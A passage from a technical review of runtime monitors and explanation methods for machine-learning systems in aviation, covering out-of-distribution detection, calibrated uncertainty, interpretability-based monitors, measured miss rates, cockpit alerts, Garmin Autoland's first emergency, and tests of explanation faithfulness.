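An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the data on which engineers trained the network. To detect such inputs, Torens and colleagues calculated four properties of each image: its brightness, its colour saturation, the variety of its grey levels and the share of its pixels that lie on edges. If *x* lists these four values, the monitor can measure how unusual the image is by

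*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the average over the training images and Σ is their covariance. The formula has the same form as the chi-square test for residuals, but the training images take the place of a model of the aircraft. The monitor rejects an image when *D* exceeds a cutoff.

On the flight with the taped lens, three of the four properties looked much the same as on the other flights. The fourth, the share of pixels lying on edges, was at most 1% in the blurred images and at least 10% in the others, so any threshold between these values would have separated the two groups perfectly. But this was a single fault, which the team had chosen in advance, and they do not report how often the monitor would miss other faults. They also had not connected the monitor to the autopilot.

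A network can also classify an unusual image correctly. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a test on non-flight images, in which a network classified objects photographed from unfamiliar angles. An outlier detector flagged 1,238 of the 1,345 images. The network classified 92% of the flagged images correctly, compared with 83% of the images that the detector accepted. In another of the paper's tests, the network was less accurate on flagged images than on accepted ones, so the flag did not reliably predict errors.

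### Calibrated uncertainty

Instead of judging the image, a monitor can use the network's own estimate of its error. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to output a position *μ* and a standard deviation σ for both coordinates of each runway corner. Training with this method minimises a loss, which for one coordinate is

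*L* = (*y* − *μ*)²/(2σ²) + ln σ,

where *y* is the true value. If *μ* is 4 pixels off, a σ of 1 pixel gives a loss of 8, while a σ of 4 gives only 1.9. If *μ* is half a pixel off, a σ of 1 gives 0.1 and a σ of 4 gives 1.4. Training therefore pushes σ towards the usual size of the error for that kind of image.

The uncertainty is calibrated if errors of each size occur as often as σ implies. For example, about 95% of true values should fall within 1.96σ of *μ*. On images not used in training, the network was slightly overconfident, and σ needed to be about 20% larger. Without that correction, a nominal 95% interval would contain only about 90% of true values if the errors were normally distributed.

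To be useful, calibrated estimates must also be sharp, meaning that σ is small when the error is likely to be small. If σ were the same large value for every image, the estimates could be well calibrated but wouldn't show which images were difficult. The network's typical σ was about 1 pixel, close to its average error.

In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) used conformal prediction, which doesn't assume a normal distribution. Engineers run the network on a set of calibration images and measure how much each predicted box would have to grow to contain the whole runway. With 999 images and a target of 99% coverage, they take the 990th smallest margin and enlarge every future box by that amount. The enlarged box will contain the runway at least 99% of the time, provided the new images come from the same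 source as the calibration images.

That guarantee applies to the average over all images. If 1% of approaches were in haze and the network failed on every one, the system could still reach 99% coverage while giving no protection in haze.

### Why a network can be confident and wrong

A network calculates its uncertainty, σ, the same way it calculates its answer, with weights fitted to the training images. Training doesn't determine what σ should be for a different kind of image. The network of Valentin and colleagues keeps σ positive by taking the exponential of a weighted sum of image features. If an unfamiliar image lowers that sum by 2, σ shrinks by a factor of 7.4, even if the predicted corners are no more accurate.

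The calculation that locates the corners has a similar weakness. It scores each part of the image, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average position. The weights add up to 1 even when there is no runway in the image, so the network always outputs four corners. The weights also depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, while scores of 10 and 0 give the first location more than 99.99% of the weight. A meaningless pattern that produces a high score in one place can therefore look like a very precise measurement.

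Engineers can train several networks from different random starting points and compare their answers. If three networks place a runway corner at 100, 101 and 130 pixels, at least one is badly wrong. But networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake, just as the independently written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same inputs. If none of the training images contained snow, all three networks might mistake the edge of a strip cleared of snow for the edge of the runway. Their answers would then agree closely, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

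### Checking the corners against the real runway

The runway itself provides a check that doesn't depend on training data, because its real shape doesn't change. GPS receivers already use a similar check, known as receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, to find a faulty satellite signal. Valentin and colleagues adapted it to runway corners:

1. The computer finds the camera position and attitude that best fit the four corners, giving less weight to corners with a large σ.
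2. From that position, it calculates where the real corners should appear in the image.
3. It subtracts these positions from the network's answers to get the residuals *r*ᵢ, and calculates *T* = Σ(*r*ᵢ/σᵢ)².

The test rejects the answer if *T* is too large. The fit estimates three position values and three angles from the eight coordinates of the four corners, which leaves two degrees of freedom. If σ is correct, *T* therefore exceeds a threshold *t* with probability e^(−*t*/2). A threshold of 13.8 gives one false alarm per 1,000 images, or one every 33 seconds at 30 images a second with independent errors. If the true errors are 20% larger than σ implies, a false alarm occurs about every four seconds, so the test is usable only if σ is well calibrated.

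In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No camera position could make the real runway look like that, so the residuals were large and the test rejected the output. The researchers then added the same error to their other validation images, and the resulting values of *T* were clearly separate from the normal ones.

Other errors fit the geometry perfectly and leave no residual. The corners can be wrong in eight independent ways, and for small errors, six of these look exactly like a change in the camera's position or attitude. For example, if the network located the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions, the fit would be excellent but the position would be wrong by the distance between the runways. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated, and that perfectly correlated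 errors can be impossible to detect. An independent position from GPS could reveal some of these undetected errors.

### The Stanford study of a network's internal representation

Input and output monitors do not cover what happens inside the network. In its guidance, EASA also asks for monitoring of the situation representation, its term for the machine's internal account of the aircraft, the surroundings and the user. In May 2026, Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues at Stanford proposed a way to do this for a landing network in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They used methods from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what the numbers inside a network represent.

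The network is a vision transformer, which divides each image into 256 small squares called patches, in a 16-by-16 grid. It turns each patch into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that also reflects the rest of the image. An output head with only about 1,500 weights then scores the patches and averages their positions to locate each corner of the runway. Because the head is so small, the transformer must do nearly all the work of recognising a runway when it computes the embeddings.

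The researchers trained the network on runway images from one flight simulator and three satellite map services. About 64% of the images came from airports with parallel runways, where the image alone did not determine which runway the network should locate. The researchers therefore painted a small coloured square in the corner of these images to indicate the left, right or centre runway.

Half the test images had an average error of more than 1.9 pixels. The paper describes this level of error as typically acceptable, but also states that errors above two pixels can shift the aircraft's calculated position by hundreds of metres, mainly along the approach path. The mean error was higher, at 4.4 pixels, because the network did badly on some images where the runway was partly hidden or out of frame.

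#### Splitting the embeddings into atoms

The individual numbers in an embedding seldom have a clear meaning. The researchers assumed instead that each concept corresponds to a direction in the 384-dimensional space, and that only a few concepts are present in any patch. They used an algorithm called K-SVD to find 512 such directions, or atoms, *d*ⱼ, so that each embedding *z* is approximately

*z* ≈ *x*₁*d*₁ + *x*₂*d*₂ + … + *x*₅₁₂*d*₅₁₂,

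with at most eight of the coefficients *x*ⱼ different from zero. K-SVD alternates between two steps. It chooses the best few atoms for each embedding, and then adjusts the atoms to reduce the remaining error. The result accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the embeddings.

Next, the researchers divided the atoms into content and style. Content atoms should relate to the runway itself, such as its edges and markings, and style atoms to incidental features such as colour or the texture of a particular simulator. Because all four image sources show runways but differ in appearance, a content atom should be active about equally often in all four. The researchers measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the four activation rates divided by their mean.

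| Example | Activation rate in the four sources | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly active atom | 4%, 5%, 5%, 6% | 0.14 |
| Atom active mostly in one source | 18%, 1%, 1%, 0% | 1.5 |

The researchers labelled the half of the atoms with the lowest values as content and the other half as style. They then looked at the patches that activated some of the atoms most strongly. Of these, the content atoms corresponded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, and the style atoms to rendering artefacts and ground textures.

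To measure how much the output head relies on each atom, they calculated

scoreⱼ = ‖*Wd*ⱼ‖ × average of |*x*ⱼ|,

where *W* contains the head's weights. An atom scores highly if it is often strongly active and the head gives it a large weight. Content atoms received 81.7% of the total score.

The main network's 81.7% is hard to interpret. The researchers also trained a network from random starting weights, without the main network's earlier general image training. Its typical error was much larger, at 3.2 pixels, yet content atoms received 79.8% of its score, which is statistically indistinguishable from 81.7%. The content share therefore cannot explain why the main network was more accurate. Atoms that are active more often also score higher whatever the head does, so a comparison with a randomly weighted head would show how much of the 81.7% comes from the head weighting content more heavily.

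#### Detecting a missing runway

The researchers then built a monitor from the atoms. It combines the patches that matter most for the four corners into one embedding and finds which atoms are active in it. It then calculates the probability that the network has the features it needs:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), with *s* = *b* + Σβⱼ*a*ⱼ.

Here *a*ⱼ is 1 if atom *j* is active and 0 otherwise. The researchers required *b* to be zero or negative and every weight βⱼ to be zero or positive, so the monitor rejects an image by default, and an active atom can raise the probability but never lower it. If *b* were −4 and three atoms had weights of 2, the probability would be 2% with none of them active, 50% with two and 88% with all three. When the monitor rejects an image, an engineer can see which atoms were inactive.

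The fitting method also penalised large weights, which reduced most of them to zero. With one setting of this penalty, the monitor used an average of 34 of the 512 atoms, and 78% of these were content atoms. It separated images with a runway from images without one at an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen image with a runway would score higher than a randomly chosen one without 96% of the time.

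The missed-detection rate depends on the threshold, so it can't be read from the AUROC alone. If the scores in both groups followed normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that rejected 1% of the good images would miss about 44% of those without a runway. Rejecting 5% would reduce the misses to about 20%. A landing system would probably need much lower rates of both errors, although it could combine evidence from several images.

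The test cases were also artificial. The researchers made images without a runway by cropping a different part of a runway image, so that all four corners were outside the crop. The results show that the monitor can detect a missing runway, but not that it can detect when the network has misplaced the corners of a visible one. A dangerous error during landing is more likely to be a plausible but wrong estimate of where a visible runway's corners are.

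The labels also depend on the choice of image sources. Valentin and colleagues point out that if all four sources share a feature, such as clear skies, an atom that represents it will look like content. They studied one task and one type of network, did not remove individual atoms to see whether the answers changed, and did not fly the system.

### NASA's centreline tracking

Before a network flies, engineers can also search for the conditions in which it fails, then program a monitor to watch for them. He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, did this for a network used to steer an aircraft along a runway. The network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the difference between its heading and the runway's. A simple controller uses these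 two estimates to steer.

The search tool, SYSAI, runs the whole system in a flight simulator and builds a statistical model of when it succeeds. Each run takes about three minutes, so testing every combination of conditions would take too long. SYSAI uses the results so far to choose the next run and concentrates on cases near the boundary between success and failure. For example, it mapped the starting positions and headings from which the aircraft stayed within 40 feet of the centreline.

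It also found that success depended strongly on the time of day. The network had learned only from images taken at nine in the morning, and its performance dropped after two in the afternoon. By then the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway ahead, and the training images contained no such shadow.

The results become rules for a runtime monitor called R2U2. Many of the rules involve time, because a brief error matters less than a lasting one. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, an earlier description of the system by He, Schumann and Yu, gives a rule that raises an alarm if the heading error exceeds 10 degrees and stays large for more than ten seconds. At 5 m/s, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course would move almost 9 metres sideways in that time. The table gives some of the later rules in words.

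| What the monitor checks | Rule |
|---|---|
| Direction of travel | An aircraft near the right edge must not keep pointing right for long |
| Network output | The estimates must neither freeze nor jump around |
| Time of day | The system may operate only between 9:00 and 14:30 |
| Camera image | Brightness and blur must stay within limits |
| Switching | The monitor must not switch back and forth too often |

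After a violation, the monitor can try a second network before ending the automatic taxiing. In one simulated failure, dirt covered part of the lens. One network performed better overall but failed when the dirt was in certain places. The other was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor switches to it when dirt appears in one of those places. He and Schumann also give an example rule for haze, which prevents rapid switching by allowing a switch only if the image has been blurred for ten seconds and the second network has been inactive for twenty.

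The rules are easy to read, and each is based on an observed failure. But some check a proxy for the cause instead of the cause itself. For example, the time limit is meant to avoid the shadow, whose position depends on the sun, the season and the direction of the runway. On a runway with a different heading, the shadow could fall in front of the camera at ten in the morning, when the rule allows the system to operate. The rule also allows half an hour of operation after performance began to drop in the simulations. All the results came from the simulator, so problems that it doesn't reproduce would not have led to a rule.

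### How many errors the monitors miss

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports the missed-detection rates that the German flight tests lack, though for synthetic images. The paper tests three monitors on a network that draws a box around the runway. The first checks whether the aircraft is on a normal approach path. The second follows the method of Torens and colleagues, comparing the image's brightness, saturation, grey levels and edges with those of the training data. The third rejects a detection if the network's internal values fall outside the range recorded when it detected runways correctly in training.

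The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images under a strict standard for the box's position. The percentages in the table are calculated from the researchers' results.

| Monitor | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach path (ODD) | 77% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties (OOD) | 80% | 19% | 19.9% |
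| Internal values | 80% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 52% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of all the images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The monitor of internal values caught the most errors relative to the number of images it rejected, while the other two did little better than chance. This comparison slightly understates the ODD monitor's performance, because that monitor is supposed to reject images from outside the approach path even when the network is right. An aircraft that used all three would lose two-fifths of its images, and the network's output on the rest would be only slightly more reliable. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors with so many false alarms are not ready for safety-critical use.

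The researchers then degraded the same images in several ways, and the ranking changed.

| Degradation | Images with errors | Errors missed by the image monitor | Errors missed by the internal monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 63% | 79% |
| Moderate frosted-glass blur | 39% | 85% | 84% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 0% | 94% |

The internal monitor did especially badly in heavy noise. It rejected 46% of the network's correct answers but only 6% of the wrong ones, so rejected answers were less likely to be wrong than accepted ones. This is probably because the monitor examines the internal values for each box the network draws. If noise hides the runway so completely that the network draws no box, the monitor has nothing to examine and accepts the result.

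A learned monitor can share a network's blind spots in other ways. If it uses the network's internal values, it loses any detail that the network has discarded. If it was trained on the same images as the network, it may treat a feature common to all of them as a sign of safety. The image monitor avoids the first problem because it works directly from the pixels. In heavy noise, it caught every error, but only because it rejected every image, including the 18% that the network got right.

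## Generating explanations of an aircraft's decisions

If a monitor only accepts or rejects runway images, a pilot cannot tell whether it rejected one because of dirt on the lens, an odd approach angle or a missing runway, and each calls for a different response. An explanation that gives the reason can come directly from the calculation that made the decision, or from a second model that approximates that calculation and may not match it.

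### Mode displays, alerts and checklists

On an airliner, a strip at the top of the pilot's main screen shows which autopilot modes are active and which are waiting to engage. For example, it can show that the aircraft is descending at a selected rate and will start following the runway's radio beam on reaching it. The display takes the active mode from the autopilot computer, so it is usually accurate. But it doesn't show why a mode changed, and pilots can misread it.

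In 1992 an A320 descended into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. French investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet a minute. The autopilot was in a mode that treated the same digits as 3,300 feet a minute. Airbus later changed the display so that the two values look different.

The crew learn about faults through alerts, which a computer ranks by urgency. Red warnings need immediate action, amber cautions need attention now and action soon, and advisories need only awareness. The computer also holds back less urgent alerts during take-off. On many aircraft, each alert brings up a checklist.

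Engineers write these messages in advance, mostly for one failure at a time. In 2010 an engine on a Qantas A380 burst and damaged many systems at once, and the crew needed about 50 minutes to work through the resulting checklists. The messages covered the systems one by one, so the pilots had to work out for themselves whether the aircraft could land safely.

### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

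Garmin's Autoland has to inform people who may know nothing about flying. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself when it detects signs that the pilot is not responding. It chooses a runway using factors such as weather, fuel, terrain and runway length. The cockpit screens show passengers the destination, the time remaining and simple instructions, such as to keep away from the controls. A synthetic voice tells air traffic controllers the aircraft's identity, the emergency and the intended runway. The messages are templates filled in with details, so their wording is predictable, but they can be wrong if the system selects them based on a wrong inference.

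Autoland's first emergency use, on 20 December 2025, exposed this weakness. A King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland activated automatically, and the pilots chose to monitor it instead of switching it off, according to Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*. Autoland landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

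The automated radio calls reported "pilot incapacitation", according to Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*. *In a first, plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated technology*, from the local broadcaster Denver7, repeated this as fact. But the operator said both pilots had remained conscious and capable throughout, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane but Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025).

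Autoland cannot measure consciousness directly, so it inferred from other signs that the pilots were incapacitated, but it broadcast this inference as an observation. The error probably did little harm, since controllers would have cleared the way for the aircraft anyway. A message that an automatic landing had begun after a loss of cabin pressure would have been true whether or not the pilots were conscious.

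### Tracing a violation to a rule

A rule-based monitor can give a better explanation by reporting its evidence along with its conclusion. In August 2026, Luvini, Longo and colleagues described such a monitor for radio conversations in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*. The monitor checks whether pilots and controllers follow international procedures, such as the rule that pilots repeat instructions back to the controller.

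Speech recognition first turns the radio call into text. A language model then converts the text into facts from a fixed vocabulary, and other software matches each fact to an aircraft and adds that aircraft's reported position and movement. The result is a list of facts with times, which the monitor checks against formulas such as

**G**(instruction → **F**≤30 readback).

**G** means "at every moment" and **F**≤30 means "at some point in the next 30 seconds". The formula therefore requires a matching readback within 30 seconds of every instruction.

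Suppose a controller tells flight AZA545 to descend to flight level 120, and surveillance shows it descending 20 seconds later, but the pilot never repeats the instruction. The monitor treats the case as undecided until the 30 seconds allowed for a readback are up. It then reports a violation, along with the readback rule and the instruction that triggered it. A controller can check the report against the recording, which matters because a transcription error can lead the monitor to report a violation that never happened, even if its reasoning is correct.

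The researchers tested the formulas on 1,495 artificial situations, and the monitor gave the right verdict every time. They then ran the whole system on three busy hours of recorded traffic at an American airport, in which they had already found 12 violations by hand. The results depended heavily on the language model.

| Language model | Violations found | Reports that were correct | F1 score | Median time per radio call |
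|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 92% | 79% | 0.85 | 1.6 seconds |
| Large, with written reasoning first | 58% | 78% | 0.67 | 38 seconds |
| Small | 67% | 57% | 0.62 | 0.3 seconds |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the first two percentages. Luvini and colleagues propose the small model for live use because it is fast, but more than 40% of its reports were wrong. Even the best result is based on 11 detections out of 12, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to nearly 100%.

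They also replayed two accidents reconstructed from official reports. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The collision avoidance system on one of them, a Tupolev, had ordered a climb while a controller was telling its crew to descend. Thirty-one seconds before the collision, the monitor reported that the crew was not following the climb order. Two seconds later, it reported that the controller had repeated the instruction to descend while the climb order was active.

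That second report identifies the rule the controller breached but not the reason, which was that the crew had not told the controller about the climb order. The monitor reported that omission separately, so someone who read only the second report could easily blame the wrong person.

In the other accident, at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, a crew took off from a runway that was too short. In the replay, 35 seconds before impact, the monitor reported that the aircraft was on the wrong runway. The replays used facts from the investigations, so they do not show whether the system would have interpreted the original radio calls correctly.

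### One diversion explained three ways

Rules can also explain a choice. In a hypothetical example, an aircraft must divert and its planning software compares three airports. The software requires a runway of at least 1,800 metres, then picks the airport with the lowest sum of flying time in minutes and crosswind in knots.

| Airport | Flying time | Crosswind | Runway | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
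| A | 18 minutes | 5 knots | 1,500 m | Excluded |
| B | 25 minutes | 18 knots | 2,400 m | 43 |
| C | 34 minutes | 6 knots | 3,000 m | 40 |

A **rule trace** lists the steps that led the software to choose C. The software excluded A because its runway was 300 metres short of the 1,800-metre minimum. B and C met the minimum, and C had the lower cost. The trace is complete, but it does not show whether the minimum is sensible or whether the database has the right runway length.

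A **contrastive explanation** answers a question such as "why C and not B?". The software subtracts one option's score from the other's, term by term. C takes 9 minutes longer than B but has 12 knots less crosswind, so it wins by 3 points. The software can also look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. B would win if its crosswind fell below 15 knots. This is useful to a pilot because a small error in the wind forecast could change the answer. Saying only that C has less crosswind would be true but would hide how close the choice was. The reason also depends on which alternative the question names, since the answer to "why not A?" is the runway.

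**Feature attribution** gives each input a share of the result. It compares the inputs with a reference case, and for many methods the shares φ must satisfy

Σφᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′),

where *f* is the cost, *x* the actual inputs and *x*′ the reference. Suppose the reference is an airport 20 minutes away with a 10-knot crosswind, which costs 30. C's flying time then contributes +14 and its crosswind −4, so flying time appears to matter most. If the reference is B, the contributions are +9 and −12, and crosswind appears to matter most. Both calculations are correct. Runway length gets zero either way, although it is the only reason the aircraft is not going to the nearest airport.

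### Saliency maps for learned policies

The software in the diversion example has a formula that anyone can inspect. For a neural network, engineers often estimate how much each input matters by using the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly. A saliency map displays these estimates.

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a network to steer a simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone on a grid 40 nautical miles across. At each step the network estimates *Q*, the total future reward, for turning left by 5 degrees, turning right by 5 degrees or flying straight. It picks the action with the highest *Q*. The saliency of an input *s* is

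∂*Q*_max/∂*s*.

The coordinates of the no-fly zone's centre had the highest saliency near the zone, and the distance to the destination had the highest saliency near the destination. Mehmeti and colleagues took this as evidence that the network's focus shifts from safety to reaching its goal.

The pattern is plausible, but it is weak evidence. In the setup the researchers describe, the centre of the zone never moved, so the network could not learn how to respond to a different position, and its gradient for those coordinates describes a situation it was never trained on. The formula also measures how inputs affect the expected reward, which may not be how they affect the choice. If a change in one input lowered all three values of *Q* by 10, that input would have a high saliency, but the aircraft would make the same turn. The researchers did not test whether the map was right.

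*Exploring online and offline explainability in deep reinforcement learning* (Guo, Zhou and Wei, 2022) avoids the problem with *Q* by measuring the probability of the chosen action. To stay apart, its simulated aircraft choose every 12 seconds whether to slow down, speed up or hold speed. To explain one decision, the method makes many small random changes to the inputs, records how the probability changes and fits a linear formula to the results. Guo, Zhou and Wei intended these maps for certification agencies and gave operators a simpler display.

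### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the computation that produced the decision. A convincing explanation can be unfaithful, so engineers have to test faithfulness by changing the system or its inputs and checking whether the decision changes as the explanation predicts.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common measures for evaluating an explanation. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the network's output after engineers remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest. Sufficiency is the drop when they keep only those inputs. Suppose a network gives a go-around a score of 0.9. If the score falls to 0.3 without the top two inputs but only to 0.85 with those two alone, the explanation is probably right about which inputs matter.

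Removing an input can itself distort the result. If engineers replace the airspeed with zero, the network may fail because it was not trained on flight at zero knots. A test called ROAD, which *Smaller is Better* (2025) applied to AI for road vehicles, replaces the removed values with noisy estimates so that the input still looks normal.

Different explanations can also score about equally well. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared three attribution methods on networks that plan delivery routes. Disturbing the stop that an explanation ranked highest changed the network's decision in about half of all steps. The three methods scored almost the same, although they highlighted different kinds of information. The paper also repeated the test on networks with random weights. In one case, the decision still changed 27% of the time, compared with 47% for the trained network, so more than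 half of the apparent success required no learned knowledge.

The effect of an input to a controller may appear only later in the flight. To capture this kind of delayed effect in robots, *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) reran whole tasks with the top-ranked inputs replaced. Its method scored 0.81 at finding the inputs that the robot needed to succeed, compared with 0.67 for a method based only on the robot's next action. A simpler method that left out one input at a time scored 0.78, which was not clearly worse than 0.81.

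### Accurate labels with little effect

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated formation flight to show how far accuracy and faithfulness can diverge. It studies a learned policy that follows another aircraft through manoeuvres. Four concepts from pilots' vocabulary describe the policy's behaviour: lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive. Exactly two apply at any moment, one for pursuit and one for vertical movement.

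An explainer from earlier research labels the current manoeuvre and passes its concept values to a final layer that calculates the pitch and roll commands. It chose the right pursuit concept 91% of the time and the right vertical concept 98% of the time. To find out whether the commands depended on those concepts, Rountree and colleagues took concept values from similar flight situations, swapped them one group at a time and measured how far the commands moved. The share of the effect carried by the concepts that applied was

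ρ_active = Σ_active‖IEⱼ‖ / Σ_all‖IEⱼ‖,

where IEⱼ is the change in the commands due to concept *j*.

Only 50% of the effect came through the concepts that applied. Two of the four concepts always apply, so an effect spread evenly across all four, regardless of the labels, would give the same result. A pilot might read a correct explanation, "lead pursuit, climb", while half of the effect came through the values for lag pursuit and dive.

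The researchers then built an explainer in which concepts that do not apply have almost no influence, and trained it to make the commands depend on the concepts that do apply. The share rose to 94.5%, while the error in the commands stayed about the same. Most of the gain came from the new design, which reached 88% without the special training. In a separate set of runs, errors in 10% of the training labels cut the share from 97% to 72% but hardly changed the accuracy of the concepts, so an engineer who checked only the accuracy would have missed the problem.

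The new explainer also replaces the last part of the original policy. Its explanations are faithful if the modified network flies the aircraft. If the original network stays in control, the explanations describe a different model that usually gives similar commands.

### Decision trees fitted to a controller

*Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026) distinguishes policies that are designed to be transparent from those that engineers analyse after training. The cost formula in the diversion example is transparent. A surrogate is a simpler model that engineers fit to a trained controller. Decision trees are a popular choice of surrogate because people can read them as if-then rules.

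To build the tree, engineers run the controller, record each state and the action it chose, and fit the tree to these pairs. The tree may then do badly in states that the controller never reaches. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses an algorithm called DAgger, which also collects states that the tree's actions lead to and trains the tree on the controller's actions in those states. This matters most if the tree will replace the controller, because the tree's mistakes can then take the aircraft into unfamiliar states. If the tree is used only for explanation, the controller keeps flying the aircraft.

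Fidelity is the share of states in which the surrogate and the original choose the same action:

fidelity = (1/*N*) Σ 1[π_tree(*s*ᵢ) = π(*s*ᵢ)].

*ReShap* (2026) uses this measure for simple models of game-playing networks. Many explanations can be wrong even when fidelity is high. With a decision every 12 seconds, as in the study by Guo and colleagues, a fidelity of 99% means the simple model and the network disagree about three times an hour for each aircraft. These disagreements will often be over close decisions, which are the ones people most want explained. Even when the two models agree, they may base the decision on different factors.

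In the student project *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) fitted a decision tree to a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. An ordinary tree tests one variable at a time, so they added an input that combines the pole's angle with its speed of rotation. The tree balanced the pole in all 50 trials, using at most seven tests per decision. But a tree has a fixed set of outputs, and it switched rapidly between pushing left and right where the network had pushed smoothly. On an aircraft, this switching would wear out the actuators. A tree used only for explanation would give reasons for sudden reversals that the controller never made.

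Their account of the pole's motion is also inconsistent. They say the pole swings about 0.5 radians in each direction, but a trial ends in failure when the pole reaches 0.21 radians.

Guo and colleagues gave operators a soft decision tree, in which each branch weighs all the inputs instead of testing one. The display draws inputs with large weights more prominently, which can mislead because an input's effect is its weight times its value. For example, an input with a weight of 2 and a value of 0.1 would look more important than one with a weight of 0.5 and a value of 3, even though the first contributes 0.2 and the second 1.5.

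A tree's size also limits how well it can explain decisions. A tree with seven levels has at most 128 endpoints, but one with twenty can have more than a million. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that trees for safety shields, which block a learned policy's dangerous actions, become too large to explain anything in practice because a shield may permit several actions in the same state. EASN, a European aeronautics research network, describes a project that extracts trees from neural networks that plan paths for several drones at once, but its summary gives no fidelity figure.

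### Text from language models

A language model can turn rules and numbers into ordinary sentences and answer follow-up questions. Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, fitted fuzzy if-then rules to a controller and had a language model select a suitable analysis and write the report. They also refined the rules by simulating the system twice, once under the original controller and once under the surrogate, and reducing

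Σₜ(*x*(*t*) − *x̂*(*t*))²,

the squared difference between the two paths. This catches small errors in the commands that build up into a large difference in motion. Yin and colleagues tested the system on a pendulum and a small ground robot, and used simulated users to evaluate the interface, so the results do not show how pilots would respond.

Errors can enter when a surrogate approximates the controller and again when text describes the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate picks the same action as the controller in 95% of states and the text describes the surrogate correctly 98% of the time. If these errors are independent, only about 93% of the explanations will accurately describe a rule that at least picks the controller's action.

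A language model that sees only the decision has to guess the reason. In the diversion example, it might write that the aircraft is going to C because C is the nearest suitable airport. B is nearer and also meets the runway requirement, but the explanation sounds sensible, and a pilot with little time would probably accept it.

A cockpit system would be safer if the language model were given the planner's record and an ordinary program checked every airport, number and comparison in the model's text before displaying it. For urgent messages, fixed sentences with blanks to fill in are faster and easier to verify. The speech monitor uses a language model more safely, to extract facts that a controller can check, and explicit formulas decide whether anyone broke a rule.

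### Machine self-confidence

An explanation of a choice does not show how likely the plan is to work. Machine self-confidence is a system's own estimate of its ability to complete a task, given uncertainty in its knowledge, condition and reasoning. *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017) describes an early proposal to report self-confidence on a scale from −1 (no confidence) to 1 (complete confidence). By then, researchers had developed two of the proposal's five components in mathematical form: the expected outcome and the quality of the planning software.

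To assess the outcome, the system simulates the task many times and compares the results with a threshold that the user sets. One way to calculate the score is

confidence = (*U* − *L*)/(*U* + *L*),

where *U* is the average amount by which results exceed the threshold and *L* the average amount by which they fall short, with zeros for the runs on the other side. Suppose a delivery drone must land with a certain battery reserve. In 80 of 100 simulations it has 10 minutes more than the reserve, and in 20 it has 20 minutes less. Then *U* is 8, *L* is 4 and the score is 0.33. If the shortfalls were only 5 minutes, the score would be 0.78. The chance of meeting the target is 80% in both cases, so the score also reflects how badly things could go.

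*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) used 100 simulations in this way and turned the score into a sentence, for example that the green robot had "good confidence" in reaching its goal. Such labels are easy to read, but 100 simulations are far too few for a claim about flight safety. Even if all 100 succeeded, the failure rate could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence.

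Several experiments suggest that these reports help people supervise robots. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) reviews one in which people supervised simulated deliveries. Those who received reports on both the expected outcome and the planning software completed more deliveries on average than the other groups and trusted the system slightly more. Another experiment compared the reports with randomly generated ones to test whether the content mattered, and a third used a physical robot. Both found similar benefits, but the tasks were navigation and search, with much less at stake than in a cockpit.

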